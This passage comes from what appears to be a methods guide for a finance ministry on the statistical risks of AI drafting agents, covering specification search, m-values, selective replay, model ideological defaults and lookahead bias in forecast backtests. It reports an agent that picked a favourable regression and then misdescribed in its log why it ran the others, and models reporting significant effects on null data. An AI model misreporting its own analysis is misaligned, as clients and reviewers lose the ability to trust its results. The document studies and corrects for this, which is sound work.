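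The prompts were stronger than a passing remark about someone's views, because they told agents to approach the analysis from their stated perspective and reminded them of it in every round. Newer models also seem less affected by this kind of steering. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reran the immigration experiment with the original prompts. It found much the same gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent on either side reported a significant result that matched its belief. This fits the immigration study in the previous section, in which a stated belief hardly affected Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

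Newer models still select results, though for a different reason. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna simulated data from a job programme that had no effect on anything, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. It reported a statistically significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of the four models tested, at 54%. A minister's office that asks for "the strongest evidence on the credit" makes much the same request, without naming a preferred answer.

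### The m-value

If a reviewer can't see the discarded specifications, one remedy is to recreate them. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, short for multiverse value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of other acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it).

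A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1, and a result far out on either side has one near 0. The procedure for estimating it, which they call *Agentic Bootstrap*, works like this:

1. A language model writes personas for the question: one in favour, one against and one neutral.
2. Several agents take on each persona, analyse the data and log every specification they run.
3. One agent repairs faulty statistical tests, and a model from a different company rejects any analysis with a serious error.
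4. The surviving results form the reference distribution.
5. The researcher finds the reported result's place in that distribution and calculates m.

Suppose 400 analyses of the tax credit survive, and the ministry's draft reports that the credit recovers 60% of its cost. Eight of the 400 give 60% or more. The smaller share is 8 ÷ 400, or 2%, and m is twice that, or 0.04. If the draft had reported 35%, and 180 analyses gave that figure or more, m would be 0.90.

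For the immigration question, 60 agents ran more than 6,000 specifications for about $100, and 4,392 of these were kept. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strong negative effect to a significant positive one, a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. A confidence interval shows how much a result could vary with a different sample of people, so on this question the choice of analysis mattered more than the choice of sample.

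Miao and colleagues then placed 897 human specifications in this distribution. If people had picked their analyses at random from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for humans and 16.7% for the agents. They see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

There is some reason to doubt that the agents sampled the reasonable analyses fairly, as that reading requires. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. In Gao and Xiao's stock-market experiment, too, agents explored fewer options than human teams had, and different model families tended to use different measures. If the agents' range is too narrow, an honest human result can look extreme. Rebuilding the distribution with GPT-5.4 led to the same verdict on 93% of the human results, which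 suggests that the choice between those two models makes little difference, but both may omit the same methods.

The m-value also depends on the choice of personas. Suppose the ministry adds an enthusiast for tax credits, whose agents contribute another 200 acceptable analyses, 40 of which give 60% or more. Now 48 of the 600 analyses give 60% or more, and the draft's m-value rises from 0.04 to 0.16, although neither the data nor the draft has changed. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared set of analyses. A ministry should therefore fix the personas before it sees the draft's result.

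A small m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. In Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment, only a few runs allowed for gradual price increases, which was the right choice. An unusual result needs explaining, and sometimes the reason is that the analyst knew more than the others.

Gao and Xiao avoid some of these problems by listing the options instead of sampling them. One agent lists the choices that a study faced, another rates each option as valid or invalid before any estimate exists, and a third runs every valid combination. The results then no longer depend on how often a model favours an option, but they depend heavily on the validity ratings. In three of the ten studies, the rating agent rejected the choice behind the published headline result. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, which also relies on a single agent's ratings, acknowledges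 that nobody knows how much the results would change if other agents repeated the work. For a tax credit, an economist can review a list of perhaps 20 options in an hour.

### Selective replay

Gunsilius and colleagues instead use the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. Their method, *selective replay*, corrects a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the reported one if there were no real effect. The p-value is right only if the analyst chose the test without regard to the result, so selective replay estimates how much the result influenced the choice.

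In one example, GPT-6-Luna worked for a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted a policy brief to lead with the most compelling finding. The data covered 154,921 people in 46 countries. The agent ran the same regression on six questions about welfare and chose the one on support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". More immigration was associated with less support (p = 0.0123), which did not suit the client. But in its log, the agent described the extra regressions as a check on breadth that had not influenced its decision.

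The researchers then drew many random subsamples of 16 countries and ran the agent's finished code on each. They separated the favourable subsamples, where a p-value of 0.0123 or lower made the finding look at least as good as the original, from the rest. They then restarted the agent with its original prompt on 500 subsamples of each kind. It chose the same analysis on 79 of the 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and on 32 of the 500 others (6.4%).

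If there is no real effect, favourable data turn up with probability *p*. Let *a* be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chose the same analysis and *b* the share of the others. Then

corrected p-value = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

The corrected p-value here is (0.0123 × 0.158) ÷ (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064), or about 0.030. This is 2.4 times the original because the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when it looked favourable as it was overall. If *a* and *b* had been equal, the p-value would have stayed the same. The finding is still significant at the usual 5% level, but the evidence is weaker than the agent reported.

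On the simulated job programme with no real effect, replay cut the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But it missed real effects more often than a test chosen in advance. When the researchers built in a moderate effect on employment, the replay test found it 49.5% of the time and the test chosen in advance found it 79% of the time. With a larger effect, the figures were 88% and 99%. In 19 of the 99 datasets with no effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so replay produced no corrected estimate.

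Asking the agent to correct for its own search takes less computation than replay but is unreliable. On data from a classic study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and adjusted its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay gave 0.053. When the researchers restarted the agent on subsamples, its count of specifications ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of its correction depended largely on how long it happened to search.

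### What each method can detect

Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an m-value of 0.23 for the think-tank finding, which means the result was ordinary among the possible analyses. But the agent was more likely to report it when it looked significant. The two methods measure different things, so a paper can pass one and fail the other.

| | Agentic Bootstrap | Selective replay |
|---|---|---|
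| What changes between runs | The analysis, while the data stay fixed | The data, while the agent and prompt stay fixed |
| What it detects | A result far from those of other acceptable analyses | An agent that reports an analysis more often when it looks favourable |
| Agent runs in the published tests | 60 per question, reusable for every result on that question | 240 to 3,000 for each reported result |
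| What it assumes | The agents sample acceptable analyses fairly, and the reviewer removes bad ones | The sampled units are independent, the agent describes its analysis accurately, and it chooses the same analysis often enough to count |
| What it misses | An assumption that all the agents share | A poor design that the agent chooses every time |

At $1.68 per run, 1,000 replays would cost about $1,700. This estimate is rough because the price comes from a different model and task, but it suggests that replay is affordable for a major tax decision and excessive for a routine briefing.

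Whether to use replay depends more on the type of data than on the price. Replay suits tax returns from thousands of firms, since staff can draw firms at random and keep each firm's full history together. It doesn't suit a multiplier estimated from 120 quarters of national data, because each quarter depends on the ones before it, and Gunsilius and colleagues exclude such time series. Staff can still calculate an m-value there because the data stay fixed. Replay also requires that nobody rewrite the prompt after seeing a result. If the minister's office asks for a second draft because the first was disappointing, the correction no longer covers the whole search.

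### Default economic views

Neither method would reveal a multiplier of 1.4 that every agent assumed. Whether models bring such defaults to neutral tasks is therefore a separate question, and the evidence on it so far concerns the direction of effects and the weight given to different goals.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each model read a short description of the setting and predicted whether a policy or event had raised an outcome, lowered it, or had mixed or no significant effects. The study concentrated on 1,056 findings where people who favour government intervention and people who favour markets would expect different answers, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment. In 878 of these, the published result matched one side's expectation.

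Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the published result favoured the interventionist side. Commercial models such as GPT and Claude averaged 72.5% accuracy on those findings and 64.1% on the ones that favoured markets. Models with freely available weights had a larger gap of 14.2 points. The gap appeared in all seven policy areas, ranging from 20.2 points in health care to 1.0 in trade.

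Part of the gap may not be ideological. Lee and colleagues say that the mix of published results may contribute to it. The published result favoured intervention in 57.7% of the 878 cases. A model that simply guessed intervention at that rate would be right on about 58% of the interventionist findings and 42% of the others, a gap of some 15 points. The models predicted intervention at almost the same rate, 59.5%. For a ministry, the cause matters less than the effect, since either kind of lean could pull a draft away from the evidence the model was given.

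The lean also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the newest models tested but have since been superseded, were slightly more accurate on findings that favoured markets. A ministry also can't guess which way a model will lean on the ministry's own question. An investment tax credit, for example, is both a tax cut, which a market-oriented economist might expect to work well, and a government subsidy.

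Policy recommendations depend on values as well as beliefs about cause and effect. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to play a minister or central bank governor and score policies from 0 to 100, while varying seven predicted outcomes. Across 64,000 answers, high unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points, and higher inequality and environmental harm lowered it by about 14 each. High public debt lowered it by 9 points and high inflation by 7, while faster growth raised it by only 3. Four other models, all now obsolete, gave a broadly similar ranking of the outcomes for a fiscal stimulus.

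Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left, but the size of each weight depends on the contrast in the prompt. "High" growth meant a gain of 2 percentage points and "low" growth a gain of 0.5, so even the low case was an improvement. High inflation meant 5% instead of 2%. Larger or smaller contrasts could have changed how the weights ranked. The weights also varied sensibly with the task, since inflation counted for about twice as much in decisions on interest rates as in decisions on tax. The experiment is better evidence that models have weights than of what today's weights are. A client who asks for a recommendation without stating any weights will get one based on the model's own weights.

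Two other tests are less similar to the ministry's task. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four commercial models divided real social budgets for Spain and Germany among 12 areas. They showed the same bias in both countries, which the study tentatively attributes to what is prominent in public debate. *POW* (2025) reports that most models take left-wing and liberal positions by default on political questions. These are matters of opinion with no correct answer, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would estimate the response to a tax credit.

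A ministry can test whether a system has a default multiplier. Staff give the system a neutral brief that leaves out the multiplier, run it 30 times, and divide each draft's recovered share by the tax share to get the multiplier it used. They then repeat this with a model from another company. If one model's drafts cluster around 1.4 while the studies that meet the ministry's criteria range from 0.6 to 1.4, the number is probably the model's default. Staff can correct for this by putting the studies' range in the brief.

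### The assumption table

Every paper should include a table of the assumptions that could change its conclusion. Each row needs the value used, the person or evidence that settles it, a credible alternative, and the headline result under that alternative. Without the last column, a reader can't tell an important assumption from a harmless one. Fixed code should calculate that column by rerunning the analysis.

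Suppose firms invest an extra €1.25 for each euro of the tax credit, and each euro of this investment adds €0.80 to output. The multiplier is then 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.0, and the credit recovers 35% of its cost. The table holds the cost at €10 billion and changes one assumption at a time. All the values are invented.

| Assumption | Value used | Who or what settles it | Alternative | Share of cost recovered |
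|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Five years, 2028 to 2032 | The client | Ten years, which raises the multiplier to 1.6 | 56% |
| Comparison case | Current law, with no other use of the money | The client | Road repairs with the same cost and multiplier | 0%, because the repairs would bring in as much tax |
| Behavioural response | €1.25 of extra investment per euro of credit | Evidence from tax returns | €0.75 to €1.75 | 21% to 49% |
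| Output per euro of extra investment | €0.80 | Studies that meet the brief's criteria | €0.60 to €1.00 | 26% to 44% |
| Tax share of extra output | 35% | Evidence from tax receipts | 30% to 40% | 30% to 40% |
| Sample | All firms, including those that later closed | The economist, before seeing estimates | Surviving firms only, which raises the response to €1.50 | 42% |
| Controls | Size, sector and earlier investment | The economist, before seeing estimates | No control for earlier investment, which raises the response to €1.60 | 45% |
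| Interest rates | Path in the ministry's autumn forecast | The published forecast | A higher path, which lowers output per euro to €0.64 | 28% |

The minister's page can then read, "Over five years the credit would recover about 35% of its cost, or between 21% and 49% depending on how strongly firms respond." The page should also state the comparison case, since the choice of case can remove the whole gain.

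Changing one assumption at a time understates how far a determined drafter could shift the result. No single alternative in the table raises the recovered share above 56%, but with a ten-year horizon, a response of €1.75 and a tax share of 40%, the multiplier is 2.24 and the credit recovers 90% of its cost. Each of these three choices is defensible, so a reviewer who checks them separately would approve them all. The table therefore needs two more rows, one with all the uncertain assumptions at their favourable ends and one with all of them at their unfavourable ends.

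## Why accuracy on past data can mislead

To estimate the cost of the investment tax credit, the ministry needs to forecast how much firms would invest without it. Suppose a supplier offers a drafting system for this and reports that it would have predicted investment in 2009 and 2020 better than the ministry's own economists did. Even if this is true, it may be weak evidence of how well the system will predict investment in 2028, because its language model learned from text written after 2020, which may describe what happened in both years.

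### How a backtest works and what breaks it

A *backtest* tests a forecasting method on past periods whose outcomes are already known. With an ordinary statistical model, an economist starts at some past quarter, say the first of 2005, and estimates the model on the data as published at that time, without later revisions. The economist uses the model to forecast the following year, records the error, adds one more quarter of data and repeats. Twenty years of this gives 80 forecasts, each based only on information that forecasters had at the time.

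This procedure is impractical for a language model. Its developer trains it on text up to a recent date, the *training cutoff*, and retraining it for each of 80 quarters would cost far too much. Researchers usually add an instruction instead, such as "use no information from after 15 May 2005". But the training text still includes news reports, official reviews and textbooks that describe what happened next, which can make the model look better at forecasting in a backtest than it is. This is called *lookahead bias*.

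In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2023) used Google's PaLM model to forecast US inflation for 2019 to 2023. Its squared errors were lower than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. However, the economists in the survey made their forecasts before the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, while PaLM's training text covered those years.

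Even a small leak of the outcome into a forecast is enough to distort its accuracy score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a blend of the leak-free forecast and the true outcome, with weight *w* on the outcome. The leak multiplies the squared error by (1 − *w*)². Suppose a leak-free forecast gives a 40% chance that investment will fall, and it does fall. The squared error is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If *w* is 0.5, the forecast becomes 70% and the squared error drops by three quarters, to 0.09.

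### Why skill and recall look the same

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that no instruction to the model can repair a backtest over a period its training data covers. A backtest should score the forecast the model would have given if its training had stopped on the forecast date. That version of the model does not exist, so researchers can observe only the output of the model trained on all the data.

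When a model's forecast of a past event matches the outcome, the model may have forecast well or may have reproduced what it had read. A wrong forecast is just as ambiguous, because the model may have made a forecasting error or may have imitated what forecasters believed at the time, which is also in its training text. Researchers therefore can't tell from the output what a version of the model that had not read about the outcome would have predicted.

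An instruction to ignore later events changes the prompt but not the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned. Further training to make the model "forget" those events may only teach it not to output the information, which looks the same from the outside as having lost it.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested what instructions do in practice by telling GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asking it for US growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They checked whether its answers fell on the correct side of 2.5%. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, the answers were right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. This looks more like obedience,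 but by the same argument the model could be withholding answers. For quarters that came after its training, accuracy was 40%, although there were only six of them.

The argument applies only to tasks where knowing the future could change the answer. A model that has learned from accounts of the 2008 crisis can safely copy a spending figure out of a 2007 budget, but hindsight may affect its judgment of whether that budget's tone was too optimistic. The argument also applies only when researchers have nothing but the model's outputs. Zhang and Stadie reach a similar impossibility result for backtest scores, but show that a reference from outside the backtest, such as a comparable model that never saw the outcomes, can make the leak measurable.

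*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. The models did much better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 left 52% of that gap in place. Harder questions in the later period could explain some of the remaining gap. But on the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered the outcomes, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training had ended that September. The two models did about equally well on events that neither had seen.

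Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem. In the models built for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of explanations contained no reference to anything after the imposed date, yet these models had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the others (0.067).

### The fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, devised a check that requires only ordinary prompts to the model. *Fake Date Tests* divides a forecasting prompt into six parts: the current date, the date to forecast, the cutoff date after which the model must not use any information, the variable, statistics on the state of the economy, and the text that joins them. The tests change the dates and leave the numbers unchanged. In one example, the model must forecast the US central bank's interest rate a year ahead.

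| Part of the prompt | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Current date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Date to forecast | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |
| Latest statistics | Interest rate 3.0%, growth 3.6%, inflation 3.5% | The same figures, labelled as 2029 and 2030 |
| Cutoff in test I | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
| Cutoff in test II | 15 May 2005 | 15 May 2005 |

A model that obeyed the cutoff in test I could use only general economic principles and three numbers, and these are the same in both prompts. Its forecasts should therefore have the same distribution for both. If the distributions differ, that suggests the real date led the model to use information from after the cutoff.

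Test II moves the cutoff up to the real forecast date, as in a normal backtest. It checks for a second problem, *context bias*. For May 2005, a model can draw on detailed accounts of that spring's economy. It has no such accounts for the period after its training ends, which is the period it will have to forecast, so a backtest overstates its accuracy even if it never uses later information. If a model passes test I and fails test II, context bias is the likely reason. If it fails both, at least one of the two biases is present, and test II cannot show which.

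Eliseev and Seleznev ran the tests on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were leading open models in 2025. They collected forecasts of the interest rate, inflation and growth for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. For each date and variable, they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one, or 48,000 answers per model for each test. None of the models passed either test for any variable.

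The distributions differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. When the figures for November 2008 (0.8% growth and 3.7% inflation) appeared with the real date, the models mostly treated them as the start of a recession, but with the fake date they treated them as a warning about inflation. DeepSeek's real-date explanations often sounded sensible and mentioned no forbidden events, so a reviewer who saw only those would have had no reason to be suspicious.

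A model can fail for innocent reasons. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, so comparing May with February exaggerated some of its mismatches, but a large difference remained when both dates fell in the same month. A model might also misread the task and mistake the current date for the cutoff. To check whether forecasts change simply because the date does, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff near the models' release and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed a little, but generally much less than they did between the real and fake dates.

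Passing the test proves even less, because both forecasts could draw on the same leaked information, or two biases could cancel out. A pass is therefore only limited evidence for a model, while a failure is enough to cast serious doubt on the backtest.

### Two distributions for one forecast

Suppose the ministry applies test I to the supplier's system, using statistics from November 2008. The cutoff is November 2005 in both prompts, and the fake date is also in November, to avoid seasonal effects. The system makes 100 forecasts of investment growth over the next year under each date, with these invented results:

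| Forecast of investment growth | Real date (November 2008) | Fake date (November 2030) |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 45 | 5 |
| −5% | 35 | 15 |
| 0% | 15 | 50 |
| 5% | 5 | 30 |
| Average | −6.0% | 0.25% |

Eliseev and Seleznev compare such columns with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative shares. Here 80% of the real-date forecasts are −5% or lower, against 20% of the fake-date ones, so the statistic is 0.60. To see whether chance could explain this gap, staff pool the 200 forecasts, split them at random into two groups of 100, and repeat this thousands of times. A random split would seldom produce a gap above 0.20, so the system fails the test.

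If investment actually fell by 12%, the average real-date forecast missed by 6 points and the average fake-date forecast by about 12. Lookahead bias may explain only part of this difference. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, after the cutoff in the prompt but before the forecast date. A system that used this fact disobeyed the instruction, but any live forecaster in November 2008 would also have known it. Eliseev and Seleznev found that Kimi-K2's explanations often cited events from this in-between period and rarely referred to events after the forecast date. The ministry can therefore conclude that the supplier's 6-point error doesn't show how accurate the system will be in 2028, but not that the true error is 12 points.

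### Measuring recall directly

Another approach is to ask the model for the outcome and give it nothing to forecast from. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, sent Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. The prompt asked whether the share price rose or fell that day and allowed three answers: up, down or unknown. Gao and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each answer. They define

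Lookahead Propensity = P(up) + P(down).

A value near 1 means the model gives an answer, and a value near 0 means it abstains. For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. About 23% of company-days in the training period scored at least 0.95. None of the 7,806 queries about 2024, after training had ended, scored above 0.0001.

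A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast, so a second step is necessary. Gao and colleagues had the model judge 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good or bad for the share price. They then ran the regression

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error,

where LAP is the Lookahead Propensity. A positive β₃ means that the forecasts work better where the model remembers more. It was positive, and a rise of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. In a second test, the model read companies' calls with investors and predicted their capital spending two quarters ahead, which is close to what the ministry wants to know. There the link strengthened by about 12%.

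The regression can detect contamination but not measure its size, and other explanations for the result are possible. Models remember heavily reported events best, and news about those events may simply be more informative. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappears in data from after the training cutoff, but this is weak support because LAP is then almost zero for every company, so the regression has very little variation to use.

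The method requires the probabilities of the first word of each answer. Anyone can get these from an open model, and Gao and colleagues note that the major commercial services also supply them. In its version, the ministry would ask the model whether business investment rose or fell in, say, the third quarter of 2020, and give it no other information.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, show that results from such questions must be compared with the right baseline. For each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they named the quarter and asked models whether first-reported US growth had been above or below 2%, with no option to abstain. The score, known as AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Yet a model whose training ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters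 from 2012 onwards, whose growth figures it cannot have known. Models evidently favour one answer for certain years and eras, and that answer can match the record by chance.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compare each model with models that could not have been trained on the answers. Seven ordinary open models scored 0.66 to 0.83. A series of small models, each used only for quarters whose outcomes became public after its training ended, scored 0.48. Six of the seven beat this series by more than chance would explain. Size may account for part of the gap, because a similarly small model trained on text up to 2024 scored 0.64, and none of the seven clearly beat it. The method requires answer probabilities and comparison models with known training cutoffs.

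They also tested whether this memory improves forecasts. The models read statements and minutes from the US central bank, and a statistical model used their readings to nowcast growth. With models that could have known the outcomes, the typical error ranged from 3.4% lower to 0.9% higher than with date-limited models. But with 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% to 13% or more. A ministry that compares forecast errors with and without possible leakage will usually have too little data to see a difference, even if there is one.

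### Inflation forecasts in real time

The clearest evidence comes from asking a model for forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4 Turbo in *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked the model to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next 12. In October 2025, they made the same request for every day from January 2019 to April 2024, telling the model to assume it was that day and use no later information.

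They averaged the answers for each current month and compared them with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily inflation nowcasts. The errors are mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo error | Cleveland Fed error | Ratio | Wrong direction: GPT-4 Turbo / Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, simulated | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% / 18% |
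| May 2023 to April 2024, simulated | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% / 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, real time | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% / 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw error was lowest in real time, but inflation was much calmer by then and easier for everyone to predict. Comparing the model's error with the Cleveland Fed's is therefore fairer. In the first period, the model followed the surge and fall of inflation closely, and its error was about twice the Cleveland Fed's. In real time, its error was seven times the Cleveland Fed's, and it got the direction of change wrong about half the time.

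The longer forecasts also barely responded to recent inflation. Each month, the model's forecast for the coming year started at about the same level and had the same shape.

When Alam and colleagues asked for forecasts as of May 2021, 17.5% of the answers put inflation a year later at 8.6%. The actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the ten years before May 2021, so the match suggests that later data had leaked into these answers.

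The first two periods are divided at April 2023 because OpenAI gave that month as the model's knowledge cutoff when it announced the model. OpenAI's later documentation gives December 2023. If the later date is right, the model was trained on text about much of the second period and still did badly there.

*ChatMacro* is strong evidence against trusting simulated past conditions, because the results changed so much while the model and the request stayed almost the same. It is weaker evidence about the systems a ministry could buy today, because it tested GPT-4 Turbo, which is long obsolete. The model also had no internet access and received no recent figures, so stale forecasts were to be expected. When Alam and colleagues supplied search results, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate. The real-time period also covers only 14 months. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse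 of the Economy?* (2026) runs a live test of newer models, and the next section discusses such results.

### Hiding names and dates

If a date or a name triggers recall, researchers can remove it. This takes little effort and works with any model, but a model can often infer what is missing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stripped names, dates, places and numbers from company calls with investors, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It did so in 66% of calls by large companies in general and 31% of calls by small ones. It did much worse with single masked headlines, naming the right company only 7.5% of the time even for the largest companies.

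Economic statistics may be as recognisable as a company's style. An interest rate of zero with inflation at 4.2% and growth at 0.4% describes the United States in May 2021 and few other moments. Still, Eliseev and Seleznev read some of the fake-date answers and found hardly any references to real events after the cutoff, so a false date does seem to block some recall. They suggest that fake-date forecasts might one day serve as a cleaner backtest, but only for a model that passes test I, which no model has done.

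Masking also removes information that the forecast needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) argues that names and numbers help a model interpret a text. For example, a 5% fall in orders means something different for an aircraft maker than for a supermarket. If a forecast based on masked text is poor, nobody can tell whether the model lacked skill or the masking removed too much.

### Models trained only up to a date

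A developer can train a series of models, each only on text from before a given date, and use the 2008 model to forecast 2009. This removes lookahead bias if the training text is dated correctly, but it takes more computing power and produces less capable models. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes some of the largest so far, with up to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of dated web text. They approach the language skills of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, two small ordinary models, but remain far weaker than the leading ones. A good backtest of such a model is therefore valid for that model but is weak evidence about the system the ministry would use.

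Every other part of the system needs a date limit too. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) argues that this includes encoders, the programs that turn texts into numbers so that a system can find relevant passages. An encoder trained on later text can let in information from after the forecast date. But early text is scarce, and an encoder with a 2010 cutoff would have only 0.3 billion tokens of company calls to learn from.

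It is harder to keep later information from an agent that can search the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of two search engines on nearly 400 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, the filtered results included at least one page with important information from after the cutoff date, often because someone had updated an old page. When a model was given such pages, its average squared error fell from 0.24 to 0.10. Having the agent search a frozen archive of dated pages avoids this leakage.

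Even a model that reads only numbers may have already seen the outcomes in a client's backtest, because some suppliers now sell forecasting models pretrained on huge collections of numerical series. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained separate yearly versions of several such models on financial data and found that versions trained on data from after the forecast date gave materially different forecasts.

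### Testing only on later periods

The simplest way to keep training data out of a test is to use outcomes from after the model was trained. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend counting from the model's release date, because stated training cutoffs are often vague. Suppliers also update models without much notice, so it matters exactly which version is tested.

The difficulty is that two years of quarterly data give only eight observations. A system that guesses at random has a 14% chance of getting the direction of investment right in at least six of eight quarters. With so few observations, a skilled system and one that relies on recall can easily get similar scores. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore reject the common practice of reporting a long contaminated backtest and adding a few later quarters as a check.

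Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff has another flaw, because accuracy can fall over time without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came after their cutoffs, and split these questions into earlier and later halves. Four of the five did better on the earlier half. Auditors usually take this pattern for leakage, but no answer could have leaked. A model's information about the world is most current near its cutoff and becomes outdated afterwards.

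They propose looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while recall of outcomes stops at once. They also suggest comparing the model with a related model whose training ended earlier. When they applied these methods to recent models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged. They could have missed a small leak, but the result is a reason not to treat every good backtest as recall.

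Questions written after the event can also give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Reporters then write less about it, so a test built from later news will contain too few questions about the prospects of companies that shut down unexpectedly. Questions about investment are less exposed to this problem because the statistical office publishes the figures every quarter, whatever they show.

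The ministry could start its own clean test by filing a forecast before each quarterly release, beginning with the first quarter of 2027. It would have eight outcomes by early 2029. But if the credit starts in January 2028 as planned, the last four quarters will include its effects, and the figures for those quarters won't show what firms would have invested without it.

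## Judging forecasts when outcomes arrive late

By early 2029 the ministry would have eight outcomes for judging the drafting system's investment forecasts. That is enough to identify a very poor forecaster, but not to show that the system is somewhat better than the ministry's own economists. Waiting longer is of limited help because statistical offices revise their figures, governments react to forecasts, and suppliers replace their models.

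### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Suppose staff score each forecast by its squared error, which they call its loss. In the long run the economists' average loss is 10 and the system's is 9. Each quarter, staff subtract the system's loss from the economists' loss. Let *d* be the average of these differences and *s* their standard deviation. To detect the system's advantage, the ministry needs this many independent forecasts:

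*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of finding a real one at 80%. Here *d* is 1, so if *s* is 5, *n* is 7.84 × 25, or 196 forecasts, which would take 49 years at one per quarter. With only eight quarters, the chance of detecting the advantage is about 8%. *s* can easily be that large because two forecasters may have similar losses in most quarters and very different ones in a few bad quarters.

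Longer horizons make this worse. Two-year forecasts made in March and June 2027 share seven of their eight quarters, so an energy crisis in 2028 would throw off both, along with several others made around the same time. If only forecasts that don't overlap count as independent, the ministry gets one every two years and needs 392 years to collect enough. Overlapping forecasts add some information, but not enough to shorten the wait to a practical length.

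Forecasting more series helps, but their errors tend to be correlated. If the loss differences for *m* series have an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much information as *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent series. Sixteen series with an average correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones, which would cut the 49 years to 17. The supplier will have replaced the model many times by then, and a retired model's record is weak evidence about its successor.

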